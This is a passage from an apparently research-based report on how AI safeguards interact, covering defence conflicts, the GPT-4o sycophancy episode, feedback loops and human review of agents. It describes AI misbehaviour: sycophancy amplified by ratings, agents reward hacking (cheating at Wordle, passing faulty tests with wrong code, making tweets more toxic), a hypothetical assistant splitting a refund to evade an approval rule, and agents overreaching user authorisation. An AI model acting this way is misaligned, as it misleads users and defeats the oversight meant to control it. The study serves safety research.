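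For each model, Meng and colleagues measured the risks that its defence was not meant to reduce. They excluded results where the risk was tiny both before and after the defence, which left 166 comparisons. The untargeted risk rose significantly in 83 of them, fell significantly in 45 and showed no clear change in 38. None of the 18 models they made themselves lost more than 2.4 points on a test of general knowledge, so the defence didn't simply damage those models.

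Some of the statistically significant changes are very small, such as a fall in errors on a bias test from 67.2% to 65.9%. Meng and colleagues ran each model five times on the same questions, so their test accounts for randomness in the answers but not for the choice of questions. If no defence had side effects, about 8 of the 166 comparisons would still have been significant by chance, but 128 were. The finding that side effects are common therefore holds for these tests, though many of the changes are too small to matter to anyone who runs a product.

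One test measures how often a model fails to refuse requests for private information. The next table gives the starting rate for each of the three small models and the change, in percentage points, after each defence.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.0% | 46.2% | 2.4% |
| DPO (safety) | −4.7 | −23.0 | −0.8 |
| Safe Unlearning (safety) | −1.6 | −6.9 | +28.9 |
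| Unbias (fairness) | +0.4 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Task Vector (fairness) | +14.9 | +31.5 | +23.9 |

Testing Task Vector on one of these models would have been enough to predict that it would make the others less protective of private information. Safe Unlearning's effect on all the models could not have been predicted this way, because it helped slightly on both Llama models but did serious damage on Gemma. Meng and colleagues report most results as relative changes, which hides the practical difference between a rise from 2.4% to 4.6% and a rise from 46.2% to 77.7%.

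Across the 18 models, the type of defence partly predicted whether it would raise or lower another risk. Fairness defences raised privacy risks in 14 of 17 comparisons and lowered them in 2. Privacy defences had no such consistent effect on fairness risks, raising them in 5 of 15 comparisons and lowering them in 6.

A defence can have side effects that some tests miss. A public version of the Mistral model with Safe Unlearning refused every direct request for private information, as it had before the defence. But when Meng and colleagues used prompts designed to extract email addresses from the training data, the model produced real addresses 54.1% of the time, up from 33.8% before the defence.

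Some of these effects might come from further training of any kind, rather than from the defences. To test this, Meng and colleagues took four cases in which a risk had risen and trained the original models on school mathematics problems instead, for the same number of steps. The risk fell in two cases and rose in the other two by about a third as much as it had with the defence. So the defences seem to have caused most of the increase in these cases.

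They also traced part of the effect to particular units inside the models. A privacy defence called NPO had raised the share of harmful instructions that Llama 3.2 1B failed to refuse from 37.1% to 50.2%. They identified 83 units that pushed the two risks in opposite directions. When they trained the model again with those units held fixed, the share was 41.9%, and the defence still met its privacy target. This is a promising way to repair a known side effect, but researchers can't use it to foresee one because they have to know which second risk to look for.

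The study gave each model only one defence, so it doesn't show what two would do together, but it does show why adding up their advertised benefits is unsafe. A company that applies NPO to that small Llama model after a safety defence has good reason to repeat the safety test, even though nobody has changed the safety defence.

### When the order matters

The combined effect of two changes may depend on the order in which they are made. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024) tested 310 combinations of methods for editing facts in a model, making it unlearn material, and compressing it to save memory. Compression tended to hinder editing and unlearning, and the result depended on which change came first.

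A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit raises one weight from 0.42 to 0.44, and compression rounds every weight to one decimal place. If the edit comes first, it is lost, because 0.42 and 0.44 both round to 0.4. If compression comes first, the weight becomes 0.4 and the edit then raises it to 0.42. The edit survives, but the weight is no longer rounded, which defeats some of the purpose of compressing. Real methods are far more complicated, but a later change can erase an earlier one in much the same way.

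For two changes to a model's weights, a panel needs five runs instead of four, because the changes must be tested together in each order. Three changes can be applied in six orders. An operator can often avoid the extra runs by fixing the order in advance and testing only that one, provided every later update follows it too.

### A rule for foreseeing conflicts

If most conflicts between defences had the same cause, people could predict them without testing every pair. In 2023 Duddu, Szyller and Asokan conjectured that overfitting and memorisation are that cause. A model overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones, often because it has memorised individual examples.

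Watermarks show how this could work. The owner of an image classifier can add a white patch to some training images and give them all a chosen label. The trained model then gives that label to any image with the patch, which helps the owner prove ownership if someone steals the model. This behaviour depends partly on memorising unusual examples. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record has much influence, reduces memorisation and so tends to weaken the watermark. The conjecture also fits an exception from an earlier experiment, in which one form of watermark survived differential privacy, apparently because its marked images looked fairly ordinary and the model didn't have to memorise them as unusual examples.

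In the language models that Meng and colleagues tested, the privacy defence NPO raised the failure to refuse harmful instructions by 13.1 points on Llama 3.2 1B, but lowered it by 5.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 3.0 on Gemma. It is less clear how the conjecture about memorisation would explain why the same defence helped on two models and hurt on the third.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, turned some of these ideas into a decision rule called Def\Con. A simpler existing rule says that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages, meaning before, during or after training, and conflict if they act at the same stage. To use Def\Con, a developer takes the two defences in the order in which they act and answers two or three of these four questions:

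1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, go to question 2, and otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or all the training data? If so, predict a conflict, because it may overwrite the earlier one. If not, predict that they are compatible.
3. Does the earlier defence make use of a weakness in the model? If not, predict that they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, predict a conflict, and otherwise predict that they are compatible.

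The watermark can also be followed by a defence that retrains the model on clean images to remove hidden patterns planted by attackers. The simple rule treats the two as compatible because they act at different stages. Def\Con predicts a conflict because the watermark is itself a hidden pattern of the kind the retraining is meant to remove. In the experiment, on pictures of clothing, the model responded to the watermark 99.9% of the time before the retraining and 10.2% after it.

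### How well the rule predicts

Duddu and colleagues first checked both rules against eight pairs of defences that other researchers had tested. Def\Con got seven right and the simple rule got four. This wasn't an independent test, because they had used earlier results like these to refine Def\Con. They then tested 30 new pairs on two sets of images, and counted a pair as a conflict if either defence performed worse in the pair than alone on either set.

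They measure success by balanced accuracy, the average of two shares: the compatible pairs that a rule gets right and the conflicting pairs that it gets right. Def\Con recognised all 22 compatible pairs and 5 of the 8 conflicts, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{22}{22}+\frac{5}{8}\right) \approx 81\%.$$

The simple rule scored 36%, because it got 16 of the compatible pairs right and none of the conflicts. That is a feeble competitor. A rule that called every pair compatible would have scored 50%. (After the researchers adjusted the settings of the defences, one of the three conflicts that Def\Con had missed went away, and its score rose to 86%. The prediction hadn't changed.)

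The five conflicts Def\Con caught are also very alike. In each, an owner plants a hidden pattern as a watermark and a later defence removes hidden patterns. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that Def\Con can spot this mechanism, but little evidence about whether it can spot others.

One of the pairs that Def\Con got wrong combined training for fairness with a method that identifies stolen models by where they draw the line between categories. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the fairness training moved that line. Def\Con checks whether the later defence undermines the earlier one, but here the earlier one seems to have undermined the later one. Another pair it got wrong combined training against deliberately misleading images with pruning, which deletes parts of a model to remove hidden patterns. On photographs of faces, the model correctly classified 37.4% of the misleading images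 with the training alone and none after pruning. The two defences may have depended on the same parts of the model, a possibility that none of the four questions covers.

For someone who wants to avoid harm, a missed conflict is usually worse than a false alarm. Of the 25 pairs that Def\Con passed, 3 conflicted. A developer could reasonably use the rule to reject pairs without testing them, but would still need to test the pairs it passes.

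### From classifiers to agents

Duddu and colleagues tested all 30 new pairs on small image classifiers. They left for future work ten pairs in which both defences act during training, where Def\Con always predicts a conflict. That gap matters for language models because their developers often apply several rounds of safety training. If Def\Con were right about all such pairs, every round would damage the one before. Duddu and colleagues also tried five combinations of three defences, but these had all looked compatible in advance, so the trials couldn't show whether the rule can detect a failure that occurs only when three defences are combined.

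Another limit of the rule is that it predicts only whether two defences will keep working, which is not the question an agent's operator faces. No defence is broken at Bob's bank. Both updates there come after training and each changes one small thing, so they would pass questions 1 and 2 on a straightforward reading.

There is thus direct evidence that harmful combinations occur in language-model agents, but only indirect evidence that anyone can foresee them. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a forecast by using a map to propose groups of updates before the agent has used them together. They don't report how many of the 40 failures stopped using the map came from these predicted groups and how many came from groups the agent had already used together.

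A direct test would take fairly little work to add to their experiment. Before the fourth run of each panel, an analyst or a program would read the two updates and predict whether they will do harm together. Accuracy would be a poor measure of success, because someone who predicted "safe" every time would be right in 98.5% of the Agent Security Bench panels. But a forecast could be useful without being very accurate. Suppose an analyst flagged 100 of the 1,243 panels, and these included 15 of the 19 failures. Despite the 85 false alarms, the team could find most of the failures by doing the joint run only on flagged panels, which is about a twelfth of the total.

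## How users and environments respond over time

In the experiments on combined changes, every run ended before anyone could react to it. In ordinary use, people rate the replies, change how they use the system, and supply data for the next round of training. An agent's actions also change the files, web pages and error messages that it reads later.

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sort feedback loops in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* by what a system's decisions affect: the people themselves, the recorded data about them, the outcomes the system predicts, who keeps using the system, or the model when someone retrains it. Their examples come from lending, college admissions and news recommendation, but chatbots have similar loops. A flattering assistant may change what a user believes, drive away people who dislike flattery, and collect ratings that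 make the next version more flattering. A researcher can look for the change in belief after one conversation, but the effect on the next version appears only after a training run.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, gives the company's account of how this happened.

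OpenAI updates GPT-4o by giving it prompts, scoring its responses with several reward signals, and adjusting the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Developers test many small changes independently, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model before release. The candidate changes in April included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

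Before the launch, the combined model went through these tests, among others:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed datasets | Generally good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about tone and style |
| A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version | The users seemed to like it |

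The company launched the model because users liked it, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, staff could see problems in the model's behavior. They changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knows what it changed and what its tests showed, but it is less sure of the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly. Outsiders can't check this explanation because the account gives no sycophancy scores for the separate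 changes.

### Interaction or feedback

The changes seemed harmless individually, but the tests didn't measure sycophancy, so the harm they did in combination doesn't show that they interacted. Suppose each of three changes made another 4% of replies sycophantic. If nobody counted sycophantic replies, all three changes would have looked fine, and the combined model would have been 12 percentage points worse without any interaction.

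A real interaction is also plausible. Suppose training favours whichever of two replies has the higher total score, and the main reward signal puts a frank reply 0.4 ahead of a flattering one. The new ratings signal and some other change each shift the balance 0.3 towards flattery. The frank reply still leads by 0.1 with either change alone, but trails by 0.2 with both. The effects on the scores add up, but the model's behaviour shifts only when both changes are present.

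OpenAI missed the sycophancy problem in GPT-4o because it had no measure of sycophancy. It did test the combined model, on fixed datasets, with experts and with users, and a full factorial experiment with the same measures would have missed the problem too. So the case isn't quite a warning against testing changes one at a time, though people sometimes tell it that way.

The feedback in the story came from user approval, which influenced the update twice. Ratings of earlier replies helped train the model, and the company then released the trained model because users approved of it in the A/B test. If people tend to like agreeable replies, the training signal and the A/B test have the same bias, so the test is a poor check on the training, just as a second filter is a poor backup if it misses the same requests as the first.

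The feedback loop had little chance to repeat, because the company withdrew the model within days and doesn't report training a successor on the ratings that the sycophantic version received. The case therefore gives some evidence that ratings can push a model towards sycophancy, but none about how sycophantic a model would become over repeated rounds.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give expert testers more weight and sometimes offer early versions to volunteers. The sycophancy tests supply the missing measure, and the power to block a launch lets the company overrule users' approval when that approval is part of the problem.

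### What people approve of

Ratings can create a feedback loop that makes a model more sycophantic only if people prefer sycophantic replies and training passes that preference on to the model. The evidence that people prefer such replies is quite strong.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, randomly assigned 800 people to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot and asked them to discuss a conflict from their own lives with it for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version were about 1.0 point more convinced that they had been in the right and 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship than the other group. They also rated the replies 0.46 points higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Results were similar for another 804 people who read a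 reply about an imaginary dispute.

A later version in *Science*, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covers three experiments and 2,405 people. It again reports that even one exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility. The live experiment measured what people said they would do after a single session, so it can't show whether they came back or whether their ratings changed any model.

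Ratings from ordinary use support the same conclusion. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched a sample of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead people to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements or act against their own values. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

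In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated exchanges, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Approval was also above average when a user had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when a user had acted on the assistant's advice in a way that didn't fit their values, often with signs of regret. Users can only mark down harms they notice, so ratings may correct some kinds of harm while encouraging others.

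This evidence is observational, and each rating covers a whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. But it fits the randomised results from Cheng and colleagues, who compared the two kinds of reply.

Whether training passes the preference on seems to depend on how a developer uses the ratings. Many developers train a separate preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then use its scores as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts to draw out disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and selected the reply with the highest score. Choosing from a larger pool imitates stronger training. The selected replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest.

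On those prompts, the loop gain through the preference model would be close to zero, even though users tended to rate the riskier conversations higher. By contrast, the GPT-4o update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a separate reward signal. A developer may therefore be able to weaken this loop by changing how ratings enter training, without changing what users like. This is still a conjecture, because the test used artificial prompts and a noisy grader, and it selected replies as a stand-in for training.

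This preference also makes one response to a safeguard fairly easy to predict. If a developer makes an assistant less sycophantic, users will probably rate it lower at first. A company that chooses between versions by their ratings would then tend to reverse the change.

### When the raters change

Trends in rated conversations can be misleading. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers don't attribute it to the models because the people giving feedback may also have changed.

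Suppose 20 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially harmful and 400 are complaints about mistakes. If a better model avoids those mistakes, the complaints disappear and 20 of the remaining 600 conversations are potentially harmful. The rate rises from 2.0% to 3.3%, although the number of potentially harmful conversations is the same. A company that introduced a safeguard in the same month could easily conclude that the safeguard had backfired.

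Pagan and colleagues describe a related loop in speech recognition. A system that works badly for non-native speakers may lose them as users. Its later training data come mostly from native speakers, which can make it even worse for non-native speakers. Meanwhile, the average error rate among the remaining users might fall.

### Feedback within a single task

Feedback can occur without retraining or even a human user. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, describe an agent meant to increase engagement on Twitter. It retrieves its earlier tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

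Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure by exploiting its flaws instead of doing what its designers wanted. It usually arises in training, but in-context reward hacking develops while the model works, as the results of its earlier actions enter its input. The model's weights stay fixed. Pan and colleagues distinguish between output refinement, where the model repeatedly revises an output such as a tweet, and policy refinement, where it changes its approach to the task.

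The online shop's assistant could engage in policy refinement. It tries to issue a refund of 250 euros and gets an error message saying that refunds above 200 euros need an employee's approval. If its instructions stress quick service, it might issue two refunds of 125 euros instead. The approval rule still works as written, but the assistant has used the error message to get around it.

A static test, which gives the model a fixed list of inputs and scores each output, would probably miss both examples, because the first tweet and the first refund attempt may be harmless. Testers could add the later stages to their list only if they knew in advance which tweets or error messages the agent would produce. A new safeguard would also change those stages, so a recording of them made without it would soon be out of date.

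Models newer than those from 2024 still have the problem. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on training models to write code over several attempts, examined what happens when some of the tests that check the code are wrong. The model can change its code but not the tests, so it can pass a faulty test only by writing code that gives the wrong answer. Even the latest models did this quite often.

In an experiment in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played Wordle, a word-guessing game, ten times in a row with a memory that carried over between games. They could cheat by finding the hidden solution. GPT-5 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 such series. They often needed several games to discover how to cheat, but after cheating once they almost always did it again. Two other models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5, never cheated in this setting.

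The paper calls hacking "addictive", but a more mundane explanation is that once the agent's memory contains the location of the answer, looking there again is the easiest way to win. Either way, the agent's memory matters a lot for predicting what a safeguard will do.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of discovering a hack in each game and uses it in every game from then on. A safeguard halves the chance of discovery to 5%. The share of games in which the agent cheats would be:

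| Games in a row | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| 10 | 41% | 24% | 43% |
| 100 | 91% | 81% | 11% |

A one-game test correctly shows the direction of the safeguard's effect but greatly overstates its proportional benefit over a long run. It would also show no benefit from a different safeguard, wiping the memory after each game, because that has no effect on the first game. Over 100 games, however, wiping the memory would keep the rate at 10% instead of 91%, though the agent would also lose any useful lessons. An evaluator can measure these long-run effects by letting the agent play more games, which takes much less time than waiting for people to change their habits.

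### Harm that builds up over many conversations

Some harms to users aren't visible in any single reply. A student might ask an assistant for advice every evening for months, get a kind, sensible answer each time, and still end up unable to make small decisions alone. A reviewer who read the transcripts might find nothing to object to, because the harm lies in what happens to the student. The harm may also depend on who the student is, since someone with close friends could use the assistant in the same way and be fine.

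To find such effects, researchers have to follow people over time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, each more or less "relationship-seeking", by adding a steering vector (a pattern of numbers) to the model's internal activity at different strengths. The most relationship-seeking version was warm and claimed feelings and experiences of its own, while the least was cold and formal.

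The researchers randomly assigned people to the versions. The figures below show the average difference between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
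| Reliance, such as acting on its advice | +2.7 |
| Rating of its helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) |

The assistant's behaviour changed people's reliance and beliefs, although the effect on reliance was small and only just significant (p = 0.042). The conversation topic affected reliance more. Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional matters or politics, and emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points relative to politics. That gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. A developer who studied only the assistant's behaviour would have missed this effect.

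In a parallel trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. Relationship-seeking had no clear effect on their belief in AI consciousness (+0.9) or their interest in AI companionship (+1.3). This suggests that one-session tests miss effects that develop with repetition. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

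People's early reactions also predicted their later ones poorly. In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. If it kept closing at the same rate, which nobody has tested, it would disappear after about twelve more sessions. An A/B test of a few days would exaggerate how much users would miss a warmer model.

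The effect of making a model less warm depends on how warm it was to begin with. Attachment peaked at a moderate strength of the steering vector, 0.5 on a scale where the warmest version was 1. These results suggest that reducing an extremely warm model to moderate warmth would increase attachment, and reducing it further would lower attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so for most current products, attachment should rise or fall with the model's warmth.

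Attachment might lead people to use an assistant more, which could deepen the attachment. The trial measured only part of this loop, because the researchers had set the length and number of the conversations and participants could not use the assistant much more.

### Time spent as a cause and an effect

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, left more of that choice to the participants. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with one of three kinds of conversation.

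People who spent more time with the chatbot became more emotionally dependent on it. However, the researchers didn't assign people to long or short use, so loneliness or some other trait may have caused both the longer use and the dependence. Average daily use hardly changed over the four weeks, so there is no sign that most people were using it more over time.

After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower than text users on a five-point scale of dependence. But they also used the chatbot more, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text users. The adjustment removes any effect the voice had on dependence by keeping people talking. A company deciding whether to offer the voice needs the total effect, which includes this one. If longer use does cause dependence, the total effect could be a reduction of less than 0.11 points,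 or even an increase.

Small studies can't settle how users respond over time. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) compared changes in dependence between active users and people who kept to their baseline level of use. The difference was −0.7 percentage points (95% interval −11.7 to +10.3), which is compatible with no effect or with a considerable effect in either direction.

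### Whether people offset a safeguard

These trials changed how the assistant behaved, but they didn't test whether people rely on it more because they know it has a safeguard, as in the example of the contract drafts. No direct evidence has turned up so far that people respond this way to an AI safety feature, although few researchers seem to have looked.

The closest evidence, from *Safety Nudges* (2026), concerns a tool that had roughly the opposite effect. The tool points out risks such as overconfidence and flattery while someone is using a chatbot. Of 45 participants, 38 said they had become more cautious while still finding AI useful. Their overall trust didn't measurably change.

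The study is small, relies largely on self-reports, and doesn't show that people made fewer mistakes. It does suggest a distinction between safeguards that remind people of danger and those that work out of sight. A warning interrupts users and gives them a reason to check the reply, which a hidden filter doesn't do. Announcing that the product is now safer gives them a reason to check less. If people do offset safeguards by being less careful, they seem most likely to do so when a safeguard is announced but invisible.

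An experimenter could test this by giving everyone the same safeguard and telling only half of them about it. Any difference in how often the two groups check replies would come from the announcement. Even a rough measurement would be useful. If unchecked use rose by between 10% and 30%, for example, a safeguard that halves the error rate would still clearly reduce harm.

### Which loops anyone has measured

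A feedback loop counts as measured only if someone has observed each step in it, including the step that feeds back into the system's input. The evidence is uneven by that standard.

| Loop | Strength of evidence | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's results change its later actions | Measured in games and coding tasks | How often it happens in deployed agents |
| An assistant changes users' reliance and beliefs, which change how they use it | Change in users measured in randomised trials of up to four weeks | Whether changed users go on to use it more or differently |
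| Users' approval makes later models more sycophantic | Approval measured; training only simulated, apart from the GPT-4o case | The same training run with and without the ratings |
| Dissatisfied users leave, and the data they would have supplied go with them | Argued for chatbots | Tracking who leaves and why |
| People rely more on a system because it has a safeguard | Argued | Nearly all of it |

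A developer could supply the missing step for sycophancy by training the same model with and without the user ratings and comparing how sycophantic the two versions are. Repeating the experiment with ratings of the new model's replies would show whether the effect grows, levels off or fades. Outside researchers could try this on an open-weight model, but they would lack the ratings that a large product collects, and the effect may depend on who gives the ratings.

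## How reviewers and monitored agents respond to oversight

Many companies add human review to AI agents as a safeguard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The effect of this safeguard depends on how reviewers cope with the work and on whether the agent behaves differently when watched.

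### A reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a coding agent whose actions first go through a guard, a program that gives each action a risk score. The guard lets actions that score below a threshold run automatically and escalates the rest to a person, who approves or rejects them. Turan tested this on 125 sample actions and labelled 83 of them dangerous, meaning they needed at least approval.

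Lowering the threshold means that the guard lets fewer dangerous actions through on its own, but it also gives the reviewer more work. Turan assumes that a reviewer catches every danger for the first *C* reviews and then gets steadily worse. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02\,\max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr).$$

With a capacity *C* of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review. The chance of a catch then falls by 2 percentage points per review, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

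If the guard escalated nothing, every dangerous action would go through. With a capacity of 25, the best policy escalates 80 of the 125 actions (64%) and lets through about 35 dangerous actions, or 42% of them. Escalating all 125 lets through about 47, or 57%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangers missed at that share | Dangers missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
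| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Missed dangers fall and later rise because of the assumed fatigue, so this pattern is not a finding about people. Turan says so and calls for a study that measures the curve in real reviewers. He also notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so the percentages are probably too low.

In this model, only escalating safe actions can reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. Adding a dangerous action to the queue always helps. The reviewer has a chance *r* of catching it, and pushing every later case back by one place loses at most *r* − 0.2 catches, so the net gain is at least 0.2. Adding a safe action catches nothing and leaves the reviewer more tired for later cases. A guard that scored actions at random would have no turning point on average, and its operator should escalate everything. The turning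 point exists because a guard with some skill ranks many of the safe actions lowest, so they join the queue last.

Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's sample are dangerous, but in ordinary work nearly all actions are safe. A very cautious guard would therefore fill the review queue with harmful false alarms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours sending human reviewers only the higher-impact or more uncertain actions, which fits this reasoning.

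Some users respond to a long queue of approval prompts by turning review off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the users had let the agent do everything without asking. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only incidents that happened, so they don't show how many review prevented.

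### Losing the skill to review

Turan's reviewer would presumably recover after a rest. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that reviewers also suffer slower, more lasting damage, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A good reviewer has to know the task, keep track of what the agent is doing and be willing to question it. People develop these abilities largely by doing the work. Once an agent does it, they get less practice and follow events less closely, but they still have to handle the rare cases that the agent can't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

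The human studies behind the argument come from several fields. An observational study at several medical centres suggests that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies lost some of their skill. Another study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Research on automation since the 1990s describes operators who lose awareness of a system they only monitor, and research on clinical alerts examines how people's responses change with workload and repetition. The most relevant study found that experienced developers who oversee coding agents take shortcuts. They trust the agent's plan to predict what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

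This evidence makes the argument plausible but doesn't establish it. People in the colonoscopy and essay studies used AI in their own work rather than reviewing an agent's work. The developers' shortcuts may be bad habits, but they aren't evidence of decline unless the same people used to check more carefully. None of these studies followed people who oversaw agents for months and tested whether they caught fewer errors at the end.

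Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect overseeing an agent to be harder, but people may still get better at it.

They also describe a possible reinforcing loop. A tired reviewer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim. If a developer treats those approvals as a sign of success in training, the agent will produce more such plans, which are harder to review critically. This is similar to the loop between user ratings and flattery, and nobody has traced either loop through an actual training run.

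Their proposed remedies fall into six groups:

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Choice of decisions | The agent finishes a logical unit of work, and the reviewer checks it as a whole |
| Monitoring of reviewers | The employer plants known errors and counts how many the reviewer catches |
| Training | The reviewer regularly does the task without AI |
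| Workload | Reviewers take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Role | The reviewer gains nothing from an approval and has no target for volume |

Fatigue and lost skill need different remedies. If a reviewer catches errors well each morning and badly each afternoon, breaks should help. If the morning results get worse over several months, the reviewer may need more practice at the task itself.

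Planted errors could distinguish the two, but they take up reviewers' time. An employer would need about 60 planted errors in the morning and 60 in the afternoon to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of errors caught from 90% to 70%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data to judge performance.

### Measurements of over-trust

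The clearest direct measurement comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

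| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop is too large to be due to chance, and experience reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. But the drop overstates the harm done by wrong suggestions, because part of it comes from correct suggestions raising the first figure. A comparison with unaided readings would separate the two effects.

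Other reviewers do much better. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, cardiologists who worked with a language model usually noticed its fabrications, and the combination made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses, not counting any they overlooked. They could compare a written answer with the patient's data, and the model corrected itself when they questioned it. A single suggested category gives a reviewer much less to check, which may explain some of the difference from the mammogram results.

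Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, ran a pre-registered study with a task closer to ordinary agent use. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

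One group approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model allowed 8 harmless actions and passed the other 10 to the group, including all 7 unauthorised ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| | Approve every action | Model filters first | User sets rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unauthorised actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
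| Unauthorised actions blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The first group blocked the most, although it should have done worst if fewer prompts made people more careful. The filter removed only safe actions, so the second group saw the same seven problems with fewer distractions, but it did no better than the first. The gap of about 6 points between these two groups could be due to chance. The first group's lead over the third is more solid, at 20 points after adjustment (95% interval 8 to 32).

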